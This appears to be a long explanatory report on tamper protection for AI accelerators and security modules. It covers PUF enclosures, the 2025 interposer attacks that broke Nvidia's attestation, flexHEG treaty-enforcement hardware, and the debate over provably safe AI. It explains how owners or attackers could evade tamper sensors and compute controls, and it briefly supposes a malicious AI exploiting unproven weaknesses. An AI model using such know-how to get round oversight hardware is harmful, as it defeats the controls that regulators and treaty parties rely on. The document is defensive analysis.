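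The 100 bits are estimated from a simulation, not proven. The simulated attacker uses a drill 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres wide and destroys at least one electrode in each layer. Someone who repaired the tracks as well as Immler's team did would presumably have fewer bits to guess. Garb and colleagues add that lasers can make holes as narrow as tens of micrometres, which error correction alone cannot detect. Against these holes they rely on the thickness of the casing, because commercial probes are too wide to fit through beyond their short tips.

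### How many cells a key needs

*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) proves general limits for enclosures of this type. Its model treats cell values as independent and normally distributed, with random noise added at each measurement. The spread and noise match measurements of the covers. The stored corrections are public, but they are constructed to reveal nothing about the secret on their own.

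Maringer and Hiller consider two attackers, both of whom know exactly which cells they have destroyed. The "digital attacker" drills one hole and taps the wire that carries the finished readings. This attacker gets only one set of readings, with 23 of the 128 cells (18 per cent) missing, before the device detects the damage and shuts down. The "analog attacker" drills several holes to connect instruments directly to the electrodes. They assume that this attacker can take unlimited measurements with perfect precision, but that the extra holes destroy 36 per cent of the cells.

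For the digital attacker, the limit is simple. The secret bits per cell equal the information that the intact device gets from a cell multiplied by the fraction of cells that the attacker destroys. These are the rates they can guarantee for very large enclosures with equally likely intervals:

| Intervals | Secret bits per cell, digital attacker | Secret bits per cell, analog attacker |
|---|---|---|
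| 8 | 0.536 | 0.524 |
| 16 | 0.640 | 0.356 |
| 32 | 0.687 | 0 |

The last column falls because finer intervals help the attacker more than the device. With 32 intervals, the device often misreads its own cells, while an attacker with perfect instruments reads the undamaged ones without error. The damage no longer offsets that advantage. Maringer and Hiller therefore recommend hardware that prevents anyone from taking such measurements.

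At 0.536 bits per cell, an enclosure with 128 cells can protect a key of about 69 bits. This equals three bits for each of the 23 cells that the drill destroys, so the key's secrecy is limited to the information in those cells. Even 256 intervals, at 0.738 bits per cell, give only 94 bits. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, recommends at least 120.

Garb and colleagues estimate 100 bits, which is higher than either figure but not directly comparable, because their simulated attacker gets shifted values and does not know which ones to discard. However, Maringer and Hiller also prove that earlier schemes for storing the corrections cannot reach the required security without leaking information about the secret.

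A real enclosure needs more cells than these rates suggest. Dividing 128 by 0.536 gives 239, but the rates assume a practically unlimited number of cells, so that random variation averages out. In a small enclosure, the device may misread more cells than usual, or the attacker fewer, and the designer has to leave a margin for both. The margin per cell shrinks only with the square root of the number of cells, so halving it takes four times as many. Maringer and Hiller calculate that, in what they describe as a practical scenario with eight intervals, a 128-bit level needs at least 459 cells, while the 2019 cover has 128. They also show that 1,400 cells are enough, even against the analog attacker.

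Dividing the same cover into more cells would not solve this by itself. Using 32 electrodes per layer instead of 16 would give 512 differences, but one hole would destroy only 47 of them, or 9 per cent instead of 18. At three bits each, those 47 hold about 141 bits, before any margin for luck. A designer who relies on the 459 figure also has to find a layout in which a single hole still ruins 18 per cent of the cells.

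The theorems also assume that the cells are independent, which is only approximately true. Immler and colleagues tested how well a missing value could be predicted from its neighbours. With 32 intervals, knowing all the neighbours within three positions left about 3.1 bits of uncertainty, somewhat less than if the values had been unrelated. The fraction that a drill destroys comes from experiments and the geometry of the tracks, so the proof holds only for attackers who do at least that much damage.

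### A spinning mesh and a case full of radio waves

Maringer and Hiller mention mechanical properties and the behaviour of radio waves as alternatives to sensing capacitance. Two designs from 2022 use these effects to protect much larger computers, though both go back to storing the key and erasing it in time.

Götte and Scheuermann's "inertial HSM" protects a stationary computer with a mesh that spins around it. The mesh can be much coarser than a fixed membrane because an attacker has to stop it first or build tools that spin with it. A sensor on the mesh can measure its rotation and raise an alarm if it slows down. A mesh that turns 1,000 times a minute at 10 centimetres from its axis moves at about 10 metres a second, and its acceleration is about 110 times that of gravity. At half speed, the acceleration falls to about 28 times that of gravity.

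Temperature and ageing hardly affect such a large signal, which greatly eases the trade-off between tolerance and sensitivity. The weak point is the axis, where the mesh barely moves and cables for power and data have to enter. At 5 millimetres from the centre, the mesh moves at only half a metre a second. Moving parts also wear out, and the motor needs power, so the device has to either carry a battery or erase its keys in every power cut.

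Staat and colleagues use radio waves to monitor a whole computer inside its case. The waves reflect off the walls and components, so the signal at a receiving antenna depends on everything inside. A needle pushed through a ventilation slot changes the reflections. The method needs no special wrapping and could suit an ordinary server. But a working server's heat, vibration and fans can also change the signal, so the alarm threshold has to be above those changes. A needle too thin or too short to cause a change above the threshold goes undetected.

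The geometry of the capacitive cover guarantees that a hole 0.3 millimetres wide will cut a track in each layer. There is no such simple guarantee for reflections inside a server, because the effect of a needle depends on its position, its length and the layout of the components. A designer would have to find the smallest detectable needle by experiment for each model of server.

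## Tamper protection proposed for AI chips

The wrappings and radio sensors described above protect circuit boards or ordinary servers. AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar processors that do most AI computing, are harder to enclose because they give off much more heat, exchange much more data and work in fleets of tens of thousands. The protection may also have to stop the accelerators' own owner. Nvidia, which designs most of the accelerators in use, relies on encryption and signed reports. Researchers have proposed adding sensors, sealed enclosures and ways to disable a chip permanently when someone opens it.

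### What a current GPU protects

Nvidia's GPUs offer confidential computing, which lets customers run programs on someone else's machine without the owner being able to read their data. It extends the trusted execution environment (TEE) from the CPU to the GPU. A TEE is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out the machine's other software. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the system encrypts the links between CPU and GPU and between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The GPU releases its session keys only after the remote checks succeed.

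Those checks depend on a key inside the chip. Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that Nvidia burns a private key into fuses on each H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell, and destroys every other copy during manufacture. Attestation works much as it did on the IBM 4758, and the GPU replies to a fresh random number with a signed report. It signs with a key that it generates at each full reset and certifies with its fused key. Nvidia's checking service verifies the signature and compares the reported measurements of the GPU's hardware and software with the expected values.

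The H100 also defends against the cold-boot attacks described earlier. When someone resets it to switch confidential computing on or off, the chip blocks access to its memory until the firmware has wiped it.

A valid signature from an H100 shows that Nvidia made the chip and that it reports the expected firmware, but it doesn't show that nobody has opened the chip. On the 4758, by contrast, tampering erases the private key, so Smith could argue that a valid signature comes from an untampered card. The H100's fuses keep their contents without power, and neither of Nvidia's two white papers on confidential computing describes a tamper-sensing envelope or a circuit that destroys the key when someone opens the package.

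Nvidia says its GPU security system should withstand "basic physical attacks" but treats "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Its example of a basic attack is an interposer, a small circuit that someone inserts between two components to record the traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the same system, gives an example of an out-of-scope attack, in which someone opens the package to probe the connections inside it or the memory mounted beside the processor.

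### The 2025 attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the CPU environments that Nvidia's system depends on. All three used interposers on the computer's memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on machines with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which the newest Intel and AMD server processors use.

TEE.fail was a cheap attack. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that it takes three minutes and that the attacker must also control the core of the operating system. That requirement would stop a passing thief but not the machine's owner, who chooses its operating system.

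The researchers recovered attestation keys, which a processor uses to sign reports about itself. According to The Hacker News (2025), they used these keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protections. They did not need to open a GPU because, as they told SecurityWeek (2025), Nvidia's system uses a protected virtual machine on the CPU as its trust anchor, so breaking the CPU's protection also broke the GPU's attestation.

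The weakness was in how the processors encrypt their memory. Intel and AMD use a deterministic method, which always turns the same data into the same ciphertext. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how an observer who records enough traffic can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings. Nvidia avoids this on the link to the GPU by changing an input to the encryption with every message, and Nertney and Mandakolathur call identical ciphertexts for repeated messages "unacceptable" there. However, the CPU makers supply the encryption for the computer's main memory.

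The companies also differ on which attacks they aim to protect against. Nvidia's paper, published two months before TEE.fail, lists interposers on DDR memory among the attacks that must not leak data. Intel said after TEE.fail that it still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that TEE.fail compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data, but says AMD plans no mitigation because such attacks are out of scope. A customer who read only Nvidia's goals would have expected protection that Intel and AMD had not promised.

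Schneier on Security objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This objection is fair for a customer who distrusts the data centre. The makers' exclusion of physical attacks is more defensible where the data centre is honest and the likely attacker is another customer or a remote intruder. For AI rules that the owner may want to break, that exclusion leaves out the main adversary, the owner.

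A mesh around the GPU would not have detected any of these attacks, because the interposers were beside the CPU. The payment terminals failed similarly because their sensors did not cover a connection that carried the secrets. A designer can enclose the CPU and its memory together with the GPU, or make the GPU's claims independent of the CPU.

### Which owner the designers expect

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) takes both routes. It is the technical part of a series that ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned on the flexHEG design. The design adds a "guarantee processor", which monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules, and puts both in a secure enclosure. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data enters or leaves the accelerator, so the accelerator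 need not be trusted.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the owner minds being caught. A covert adversary cheats only if nobody is likely to notice, while an overt one breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne work through four uses:

| Use | Adversary | What the enclosure has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company that fears discovery | Show inspectors that someone has tampered |
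| Checking a treaty | A state that cheats in secret | The same, against much better tools |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break it openly | Disable the chip before the rules stop working |
| Protecting an AI model | Outside thieves or rogue staff | Erase the data and keys, and raise the alarm |

Tamper evidence is enough for the first two uses because the owner loses if the tampering is discovered. A company would have to keep any tampering secret among a few trusted employees, and could report only a few chips as "lost" before an inspector became suspicious. Petrie and Aarne think inspectors could adapt seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Some older seals can reportedly be broken without a trace, but breaking thousands unnoticed is much harder than breaking one.

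A seal will not stop a state that has decided to leave a treaty. Such a state would not care about leaving broken seals and could assign thousands of experts to breaking into the chips, so the chip itself has to stop working when someone tampers with it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale but adds a milder case, in which attackers spend little and strongly fear discovery. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It defines "tamper-proof" as impossible to tamper with within the capabilities and budget of any relevant adversary. This definition classes attacks by money and skill, so it has the same drawback for a proof as the Common Criteria scores.

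Neither report claims to prove that its enclosure would detect every attack. O'Gara and colleagues suggest formally verifying the most security-critical software components, but doubt that anyone could prove every component safe under all relevant conditions. Petrie and Aarne aim for flexHEG to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, and write that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. The 2023 proposal for provably compliant hardware aimed much higher, ideally to detect every physically possible attack.

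### Meshes, fingerprints and batteries

Both reports draw on the devices already described. A flexHEG enclosure could carry a mesh whose resistance or capacitance changes when someone cuts it, or monitor radio reflections inside the case. Petrie and Aarne add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. They want several sensors that can each trigger the response alone, so that an attacker can't disarm the device at a single point. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that separate protections also monitor and trigger one another, which would stop an attacker from studying each one in isolation.

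These sensors need power, and an AI chip may spend weeks in transit. Petrie and Aarne propose a battery inside or outside the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues also consider keeping chips powered throughout shipment, much as shippers keep some goods refrigerated.

A PUF enclosure, which derives its key from its own structure, needs no battery, but it has limits on an AI chip that it doesn't have on a security module:

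- Deriving the key may take seconds. That is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip, so the enclosure also needs sensors that respond within about a millisecond.
- Losing the key stops a thief from reading secrets, but it stops the owner from computing only if the accelerator can't run without something the key encrypts. Petrie and Aarne suggest its firmware or its tuning coefficients.
- If that something is firmware, one leaked copy could restore every chip of the same model, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.
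- The chip has to move the key through registers and wires each time it uses it, where an attacker with fine probes or a laser might read it. The designer would have to lay out the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without destroying the fingerprint.

Existing products offer little direct help. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale in April 2025 with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines, but little public information about how any of them sense tampering. They report no public break of these devices, but cite a successful attack on the banking software of an older IBM card, the 4758, that left the card's physical barrier intact.

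### Disabling a chip permanently

Because an accelerator without its keys may still be a fast processor, both reports look for a response that destroys the ability to compute:

| Response | How it stops the chip | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a key needed to start up | The GPU cannot boot | Someone may find a way to boot without it |
| Erase tuning values | The chip's connections no longer work properly | The owner may work out how to retune them |
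| Discharge capacitors into the chip | Excess voltage burns out circuits | The charge has to reach parts that matter |
| Blow antifuses | The circuits need a pattern that no longer exists | The chip's designer has to build them in |
| Ignite nanothermite on the chip | Heat destroys the circuits | It is experimental and needs a safe trigger |

An antifuse is a gap in a circuit that a high voltage turns into a permanent connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest scattering thousands or millions of antifuses through the accelerator and designing its circuits to work only while particular ones remain open. If a tamper sensor trips, the chip connects those antifuses and permanently disables itself. They consider this highly effective, but engineers could not retrofit it to existing accelerators because the antifuses have to be part of the chip's design.

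Like erasing fuse memory, this response needs power, which an attacker may already have cut. An antifuse needs high voltage at the moment of attack, so the enclosure must store enough charge to supply it and protect the circuit that delivers it.

Speed also matters. Suppose each antifuse takes 10 microseconds to connect (an invented figure). Connecting a million of them one after another takes 10 seconds, but the drill in the earlier example needs only 5. If the circuit connects a thousand at a time, it finishes in 10 milliseconds but needs a thousand times the current. A designer could also order the connections so that the first few hundred are enough to stop the chip.

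The capacitor method is easier to add to an existing design because it needs no change to the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues list more violent possibilities, including releasing acid onto the silicon and shattering the chip with a material that expands when hot. Nanothermite, a thin layer of particles that burn fiercely, could destroy a chip with only a small electrical pulse because it stores its energy chemically.

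For the third part of the three-part claim, all these methods carry the opposite risk to static RAM, which can lose its contents too slowly but can be reloaded after a mistake. A burnt-out chip can't compute for the attacker, but a false alarm also makes it permanently useless to an honest owner. Circuits that the burst didn't reach may still hold secrets, so the designer needs to erase the keys as well.

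### Heat, links and repair

Wrapping the 4758 in plastic limited how fast its parts could run, and it contained a 66 MHz processor. Nvidia's B200 accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts. To see the difficulty, imagine a plastic sensing layer 0.1 millimetres thick between the chip and its cooler, with an area of 16 square centimetres and a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. These are illustrative values. The temperature difference across the layer would be

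1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C

which would destroy the chip. A layer in that position therefore has to be extremely thin or made of something that conducts heat far better than plastic.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and carry the heat out through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat through a heat exchanger in the wall to a second loop outside. Both ideas make the cooling system part of the security boundary, so a tester would have to attack the foam or the heat exchanger as well as the mesh.

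An enclosure for an AI chip must also let through far more data than that of the 4758, which needed only one thin cable. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs and 128 gigabytes a second with the rest of the computer. If the enclosure covers only the processor, the chip has to encrypt everything that crosses the boundary. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power for traffic to neighbouring GPUs and about 11 per cent for traffic to memory. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce this load, and Blackwell GPUs now encrypt the links to their neighbours. Enclosing the memory with the processor removes the need to encrypt memory traffic.

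A bigger enclosure is easier to design because it does not have to fit a particular chip closely. It could surround a tray, a rack or even an entire data centre. But it should not be opened once sealed, and accelerators often need servicing. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions.

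If 5 per cent of chips failed each year (an invented rate), a single sealed chip would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting the year. A sealed rack of 72 would lose three or four chips on average and have only a 2.5 per cent chance of losing none. Designers could include spare chips, which suits systems like Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, where the GPUs communicate through central switches. Spares suit Google's accelerators less well, because each one passes data to its neighbours and a failed one blocks the route.

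If technicians can open enclosures for repairs, an owner could pass off tampering as maintenance. Petrie and Aarne therefore include maintenance rules in their plans. O'Gara and colleagues accept that tamper protection may be worth losing access for repairs, but they want designers to keep that loss small.

### False alarms in a large fleet

A bank can keep a spare security module and reload its keys after a false alarm. An operator with a warehouse full of self-destructing accelerators has to replace them. With invented numbers, suppose that the operator has 100,000 chips, and that each enclosure disables its chip by mistake once in 10,000 years on average:

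100,000 chips × 1 false alarm / 10,000 chip-years = 10 chips a year

If a chip costs $30,000 (also an invented figure), the operator loses $300,000 a year, or 0.01 per cent of the fleet's $3 billion value. A training run the size of Llama 3's takes about 2,400 chip-years, so it would have about a one in five chance of losing a chip this way, which would hardly be noticeable next to 466 interruptions.

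Such a rate is difficult to achieve. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every 50 milliseconds, about as long as one full measurement of the capacitive cover takes. In 10,000 years it takes about 6 × 10^12 readings, and only one of them may cross the alarm threshold by accident. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the threshold has to be about 7.3 standard deviations from the usual reading. An attacker can make any change smaller than that without setting off the alarm.

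Requiring two high readings in a row would allow a threshold of about 4.9 standard deviations, if the noise in successive readings is independent. The device would then detect smaller holes, but each detection would take 50 milliseconds longer. Real noise would probably include more extreme readings than the normal distribution assumed here predicts, because of events such as power surges and slammed rack doors.

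Extra sensors also add false alarms. If each sensor gives one false alarm every 10,000 years and any sensor can disable the chip alone, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year with ten sensors per chip, compared with 10 a year with one. Requiring two sensors to agree would sharply reduce these losses, but an attacker who evades nine sensors could then set off the tenth without disabling the chip.

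Few manufacturers could show in advance that they had reached one false alarm in 10,000 chip-years. To be 95 per cent confident, they would have to run about 30,000 enclosures for a year without a false alarm. With 1,000 enclosures, the test would take 30 years, and the chips would be out of date by then.

The average also obscures failures that affect many chips at once. A cooling failure that overheated a hall of 5,000 chips could destroy all of them in an hour, as many as the fleet would otherwise lose in 500 years. Batteries bought in the same month might run down in the same month. The 4758 handled some of these cases by resetting at moderately high temperatures and erasing its keys only at extreme ones. An AI enclosure could do the same and reserve permanent destruction for a cut in the mesh.

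Some false alarms could be deliberate. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might hide a weakness in the flexHEG system, then use a signal or timer to exploit it and sabotage another country's accelerators. A built-in self-destruct mechanism makes such an attack easier, so the trigger needs as much protection as the keys.

### An owner with chips to spare

An attacker who steals one security module has little room for mistakes, but the owner of 100,000 accelerators can ruin 500 while learning how the enclosure works and still have 99.5 per cent of them. The owner can also work openly in its own laboratory for as long as the chips are worth having. A state may even help to design or manufacture the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a state could make the enclosure wall vulnerable to a particular kind of laser, a flaw that other parties would find very hard to rule out.

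However, the attack is worthwhile only if it is cheap to repeat. Suppose, using invented figures, that developing the attack costs $50 million, the 500 ruined chips cost another $15 million, and freeing each remaining chip takes $5,000 of skilled work. Freeing the other 99,500 would cost about $5,700 each, compared with $30,000 for a new chip. If the work cost $50,000 per chip, buying unprotected chips would be cheaper, if anyone would sell them.

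For an owner who wants to escape a limit on computing, then, the cost per chip matters more than the cost of the first success. Petrie and Aarne write that the cost per chip is difficult to estimate for current enclosures. The cost of the first success matters more for a thief who wants an AI model's weights, the numbers that describe what it has learned, because one opened chip may be enough. The same enclosure could therefore work well for a treaty but poorly for protecting a model.

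O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting the attacker's time through planned obsolescence. Accelerators last about three years, and each new generation can fix known weaknesses, which forces the attacker to start again. If several designs were in use at once, one successful method would work on only part of the fleet. Planned obsolescence helps less if old chips remain useful, and Petrie and Aarne expect that some AI development after 2030 may run on hardware installed before then.

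### How far the work has got

As of April 2025, the flexHEG prototype monitored an accelerator's work by measuring its power use, so it did not test whether an enclosure would withstand attack. Petrie and Aarne proposed a programme of $10 million to $100 million to develop a complete system. The first of its four projects was an enclosure that would show signs of tampering, which they thought could be ready within one to three years with two to ten person-years of work. The team would adapt existing methods, and outside attackers would ideally test the result.

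They left a tamper-responding enclosure for a possible separate project, to follow if a promising way to resist an openly hostile state emerged. They thought governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better placed to judge whether one was feasible. They also expected companies to develop stronger tamper resistance anyway, to protect their model weights. The version that treaty enforcement needs, with sensors and self-destruction, was therefore the furthest from a prototype.

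Their timetable called for deployment by 2027, in time for the largest new data centres. Changes to firmware or software would be the fastest to deploy, but they rely on the limited physical protection that accelerators already have. Adding separately made parts to existing accelerators would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer starts work on changing the accelerators themselves, the new chips would take roughly four to eight years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Antifuses require this kind of change.

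Published descriptions of Nvidia's chips give no sign that manufacturers have taken up the idea. In August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* still described the protection in terms of isolation, encryption and attestation. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues pointed out that researchers had not extensively tested existing tamper defences on high-performance AI chips, and suggested starting with reprogrammable chips if manufacturers would not cooperate.

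Laws could create demand for such hardware. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips report their location so that owners can show they have not passed the chips on. Someone who copies a chip's key could forge these reports, so enforcing the rule against determined smugglers would require some protection for the key.

A law that required tamper protection would also need a test for it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest standards for AI hardware modelled on Levels 3 and 4 of FIPS 140, with additions for side channels and for the demands of high-performance chips. Whoever writes these standards would have to decide how large a hole may go undetected, as IBM, its laboratory and NIST did for the 4758, but for an enclosure with 1,200 watts of heat passing out through its wall.

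## The dispute over whether tamper detection can be proved

Engineers who design enclosures for AI chips do not claim to prove that the enclosures will detect every attack. Tegmark and Omohundro think only proof will be enough once an AI can search for weaknesses better than any human. Their critics answer that a proof about a physical device is always a proof about a simplified description of it. The debate has mostly been about AI systems in general, but the same arguments apply to how much anyone could prove about a tamper sensor.

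### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Gödel's completeness theorem concerns what follows from a set of axioms, which are statements that a proof takes as true from the start. If something is true in every situation the axioms allow, then it has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro build their case for provable safety on this theorem:

1. A safety property that holds in every possible situation has a proof.
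2. Even the largest computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. Humanity therefore needs technology whose safety has a proof.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which some true statements about arithmetic have no proof, does not block this argument. A machine with finitely many states and known rules can, in principle, be checked one state at a time.

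A small example shows what the second step does and does not establish. Take two axioms about a tamper-responding device:

- If a track in the membrane breaks, the alarm turns on.
- If the alarm is on and the battery works, the device erases its key.

The safety property is that if a track breaks, the device erases its key. This can't be proved from the axioms, because they allow a situation in which the track is broken, the alarm is on, the battery is flat and the key is intact. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any property that can't be proved from the axioms fails in at least one situation they allow. If the designer adds a third axiom, that the battery always works, the property has a two-line proof, but the device is no safer because only its description has changed.

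The second step is therefore true of the description but can fail for the device in either direction. A device may lack a proof without having a weakness. The IBM 4758 treats a failing battery as tampering and erases its keys while it still can, so the bad situation that these two axioms allow might never arise. A device with a proof can also be open to attack, because someone who removes the battery breaks the third axiom and the theorem no longer applies.

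The appeal to finite states has a similar limit. A computer's digital memory has a finite number of states, but a drill's position and a membrane's temperature vary continuously, and the attacker's tools are not part of the computer. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's own challenge problems is to bound the error in treating a physical object as a computation. Until someone bounds that error for a membrane, the Gödel argument covers the chip's logic but not its sensors.

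Even for pure logic, the theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof. A computer checking a billion configurations a second would take about 40 trillion years to check a proof that goes through 2^100 of them one at a time. Omohundro proposes designing systems so that their proofs are short. Critics of formal methods often point out that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Omohundro replies that people only need to verify programs that were designed to be verifiable. For example, the designers of the 4758's trust ratchet kept it so simple that a four-step argument covers every sequence of events.

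Omohundro has also made a weaker claim that does not depend on Gödel. Commenting on a post about these disputes, he wrote that a complex system without a formal proof of safety "is very likely to be unsafe". This claim rests on experience, which is mixed for tamper-responding devices. Ledger's researchers found 14 vulnerabilities in the software of the Level 3 module, which is consistent with the claim. The 4758's membrane fits it less well, because it had no proof and nobody has publicly defeated it. However, every known attempt was by humans, and Omohundro is worried about more capable attackers.

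### Proofs about a description of the world

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal belongs to a family called Guaranteed Safe AI. In these proposals, a verifier checks an AI's output against a safety specification, using a mathematical model of the part of the world that the output would affect. Omohundro co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper that named the family.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that guarantees from formal verification will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that the lander's software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit or defective transistor would not stop the software. IBM's ACL2 proof for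 the 4758 had the same kind of gap, because it covered the code that loads software and assumed that the tamper response worked.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a related criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that formal methods have trouble with the gaps between four successive levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. The devices in earlier sections failed at different gaps. The specification for the 4758's banking application let an insider extract keys, and the application's code also failed to enforce one of the specification's rules. Gutmann's security module had presumably erased its keys as designed, but the memory cells still held them.

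Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather list the threats directly and ask why each would or would not succeed, which is close to what a FIPS laboratory does when it attacks a module.

Some of Hatfield-Dodds's other objections do not apply to tamper detection. He argues that even a small language model has far too many weights to reason about formally. Omohundro agrees, and would therefore put a proof-checking gatekeeper between the AI and anything it can act on. Hatfield-Dodds also says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that he never proposed such a proof. Under his proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the synthesiser would refuse all others.

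This reply makes the biology much easier but relies more on the hardware. Comparing a sequence with a list is simple, provable logic. Tamper detection has to solve the remaining difficulty, which is stopping someone from opening the machine and bypassing the comparison.

### Bounds instead of exact predictions

Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that no model is a perfect copy of the world, but argues that an inexact model can still be true. Her example is a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is correct, a proof can rely on it even when the exact temperature is unknown. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

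This approach suits tamper response well because a proof needs only a time by which every memory cell has certainly lost its charge, not the moment each one does. Similarly, a proof about a membrane could assume that an intact track always has less than 10,000 ohms of resistance and a cut one always more than a million, without modelling how resistance changes with temperature. Ammann adds that the approach does not need complete data about starting conditions, the need for which was another of Dickson's objections.

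The bound also has to be tight enough to be useful. In Skorobogatov's measurements, some static RAM kept its contents for up to 10 hours in the cold. A bound of "every cell is empty after 10 hours" might be true, but it would prove nothing about an attacker who can drill in and restore the power within 5 seconds. Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations tight enough to be useful are feasible.

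In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro gave a small example of how bounds become too loose. If x is any number between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. But a method that treats the two terms separately has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it gives only the range from −1 to 1.

The same thing could happen in a proof about the capacitive cover that Immler and colleagues built. Two of its capacitances might measure 50.00 and 50.03 picofarads, and heat might move each by up to 0.1 picofarads either way (an invented figure). Neighbouring capacitances tend to drift together, so the difference between them might barely change. But a proof that treated them separately would have to allow for any difference from −0.17 to 0.23 picofarads. That range is wider than the cover's useful random variation, so the proof could not distinguish a warm cover from a drilled one.

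Omohundro points out that mathematicians can track such connections, or split the range into small pieces and check each one. Another participant in that discussion replied that these methods become far too slow for large neural networks. A cover with 256 capacitances is much smaller than a network with billions of weights, so the objection is weaker here. But someone would still have to measure how closely the capacitances drift together, and a proof would have to take that measurement as an axiom.

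Ammann also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates, and describes several kinds of proof:

- A proof that something is simply true, such as that two subsystems never run at the same time.
- A proof that a probability is below a stated limit, such as a 1 per cent chance of exceeding some temperature.
- A proof that a calculation would approach the right answer if it ran for long enough.

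Limits on what an attacker can learn from a damaged enclosure, such as those derived from the wiretap channel, are closest to the second kind. Omohundro has warned that such a limit fails if the attacker can influence the noise.

Ammann suggests that a monitor should compare what a system observes with what its model predicts, and switch the system to a safer mode if they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but thinks it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This seems too strong, because a guarantee that depends on a condition is more useful if something checks the condition. The voltage and temperature sensors in IBM's 4758 check such conditions, but only those that someone thought to measure.

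### Whether the proof belongs to this machine

Even if someone proved a tamper-responding design secure, Dickson asks, how would a user know that their machine matches that design, with the same wires and transistors and no hidden back door or manufacturing defect?

Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular device, perhaps using hardware such as flexHEG. She accepts that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with that hardware. This answer is reasonable for most machines but nearly circular for a tamper-responding chip. The device's signature is convincing only if an intruder could not have taken its key, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

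Users can escape this circularity only with evidence from outside the device. They can inspect the factory, or cut open a sample of devices, as Smith and Weingart suggested for the 4758. Sampling is more likely to catch widespread alterations than rare ones. A customer who buys 100 cards and cuts open 20 has an 80% chance of missing the alteration if one card is altered, and about a 10% chance of missing every altered card if ten are.

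Omohundro recognises that an adversary can make a formal model's assumptions false by interfering with manufacturing. For example, a mechanical engineer relies on known properties of steel beams, but an adversary could alter how the beams are made so that they fail in a particular way. He would therefore include such weaknesses in the model. This is sensible, but the model must then cover the factory and its suppliers as well as the device.

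### What physics can and cannot settle

Omohundro's broadest reply is that known physics limits every attacker, however intelligent. Critics responded that knowing the basic laws is not enough to predict how real materials behave. Engineers use different approximations for semiconductors, fluids and friction, and fill the gaps with measurements. One critic doubted that anyone who knew only particle physics could have predicted the unusual forms of ice under high pressure.

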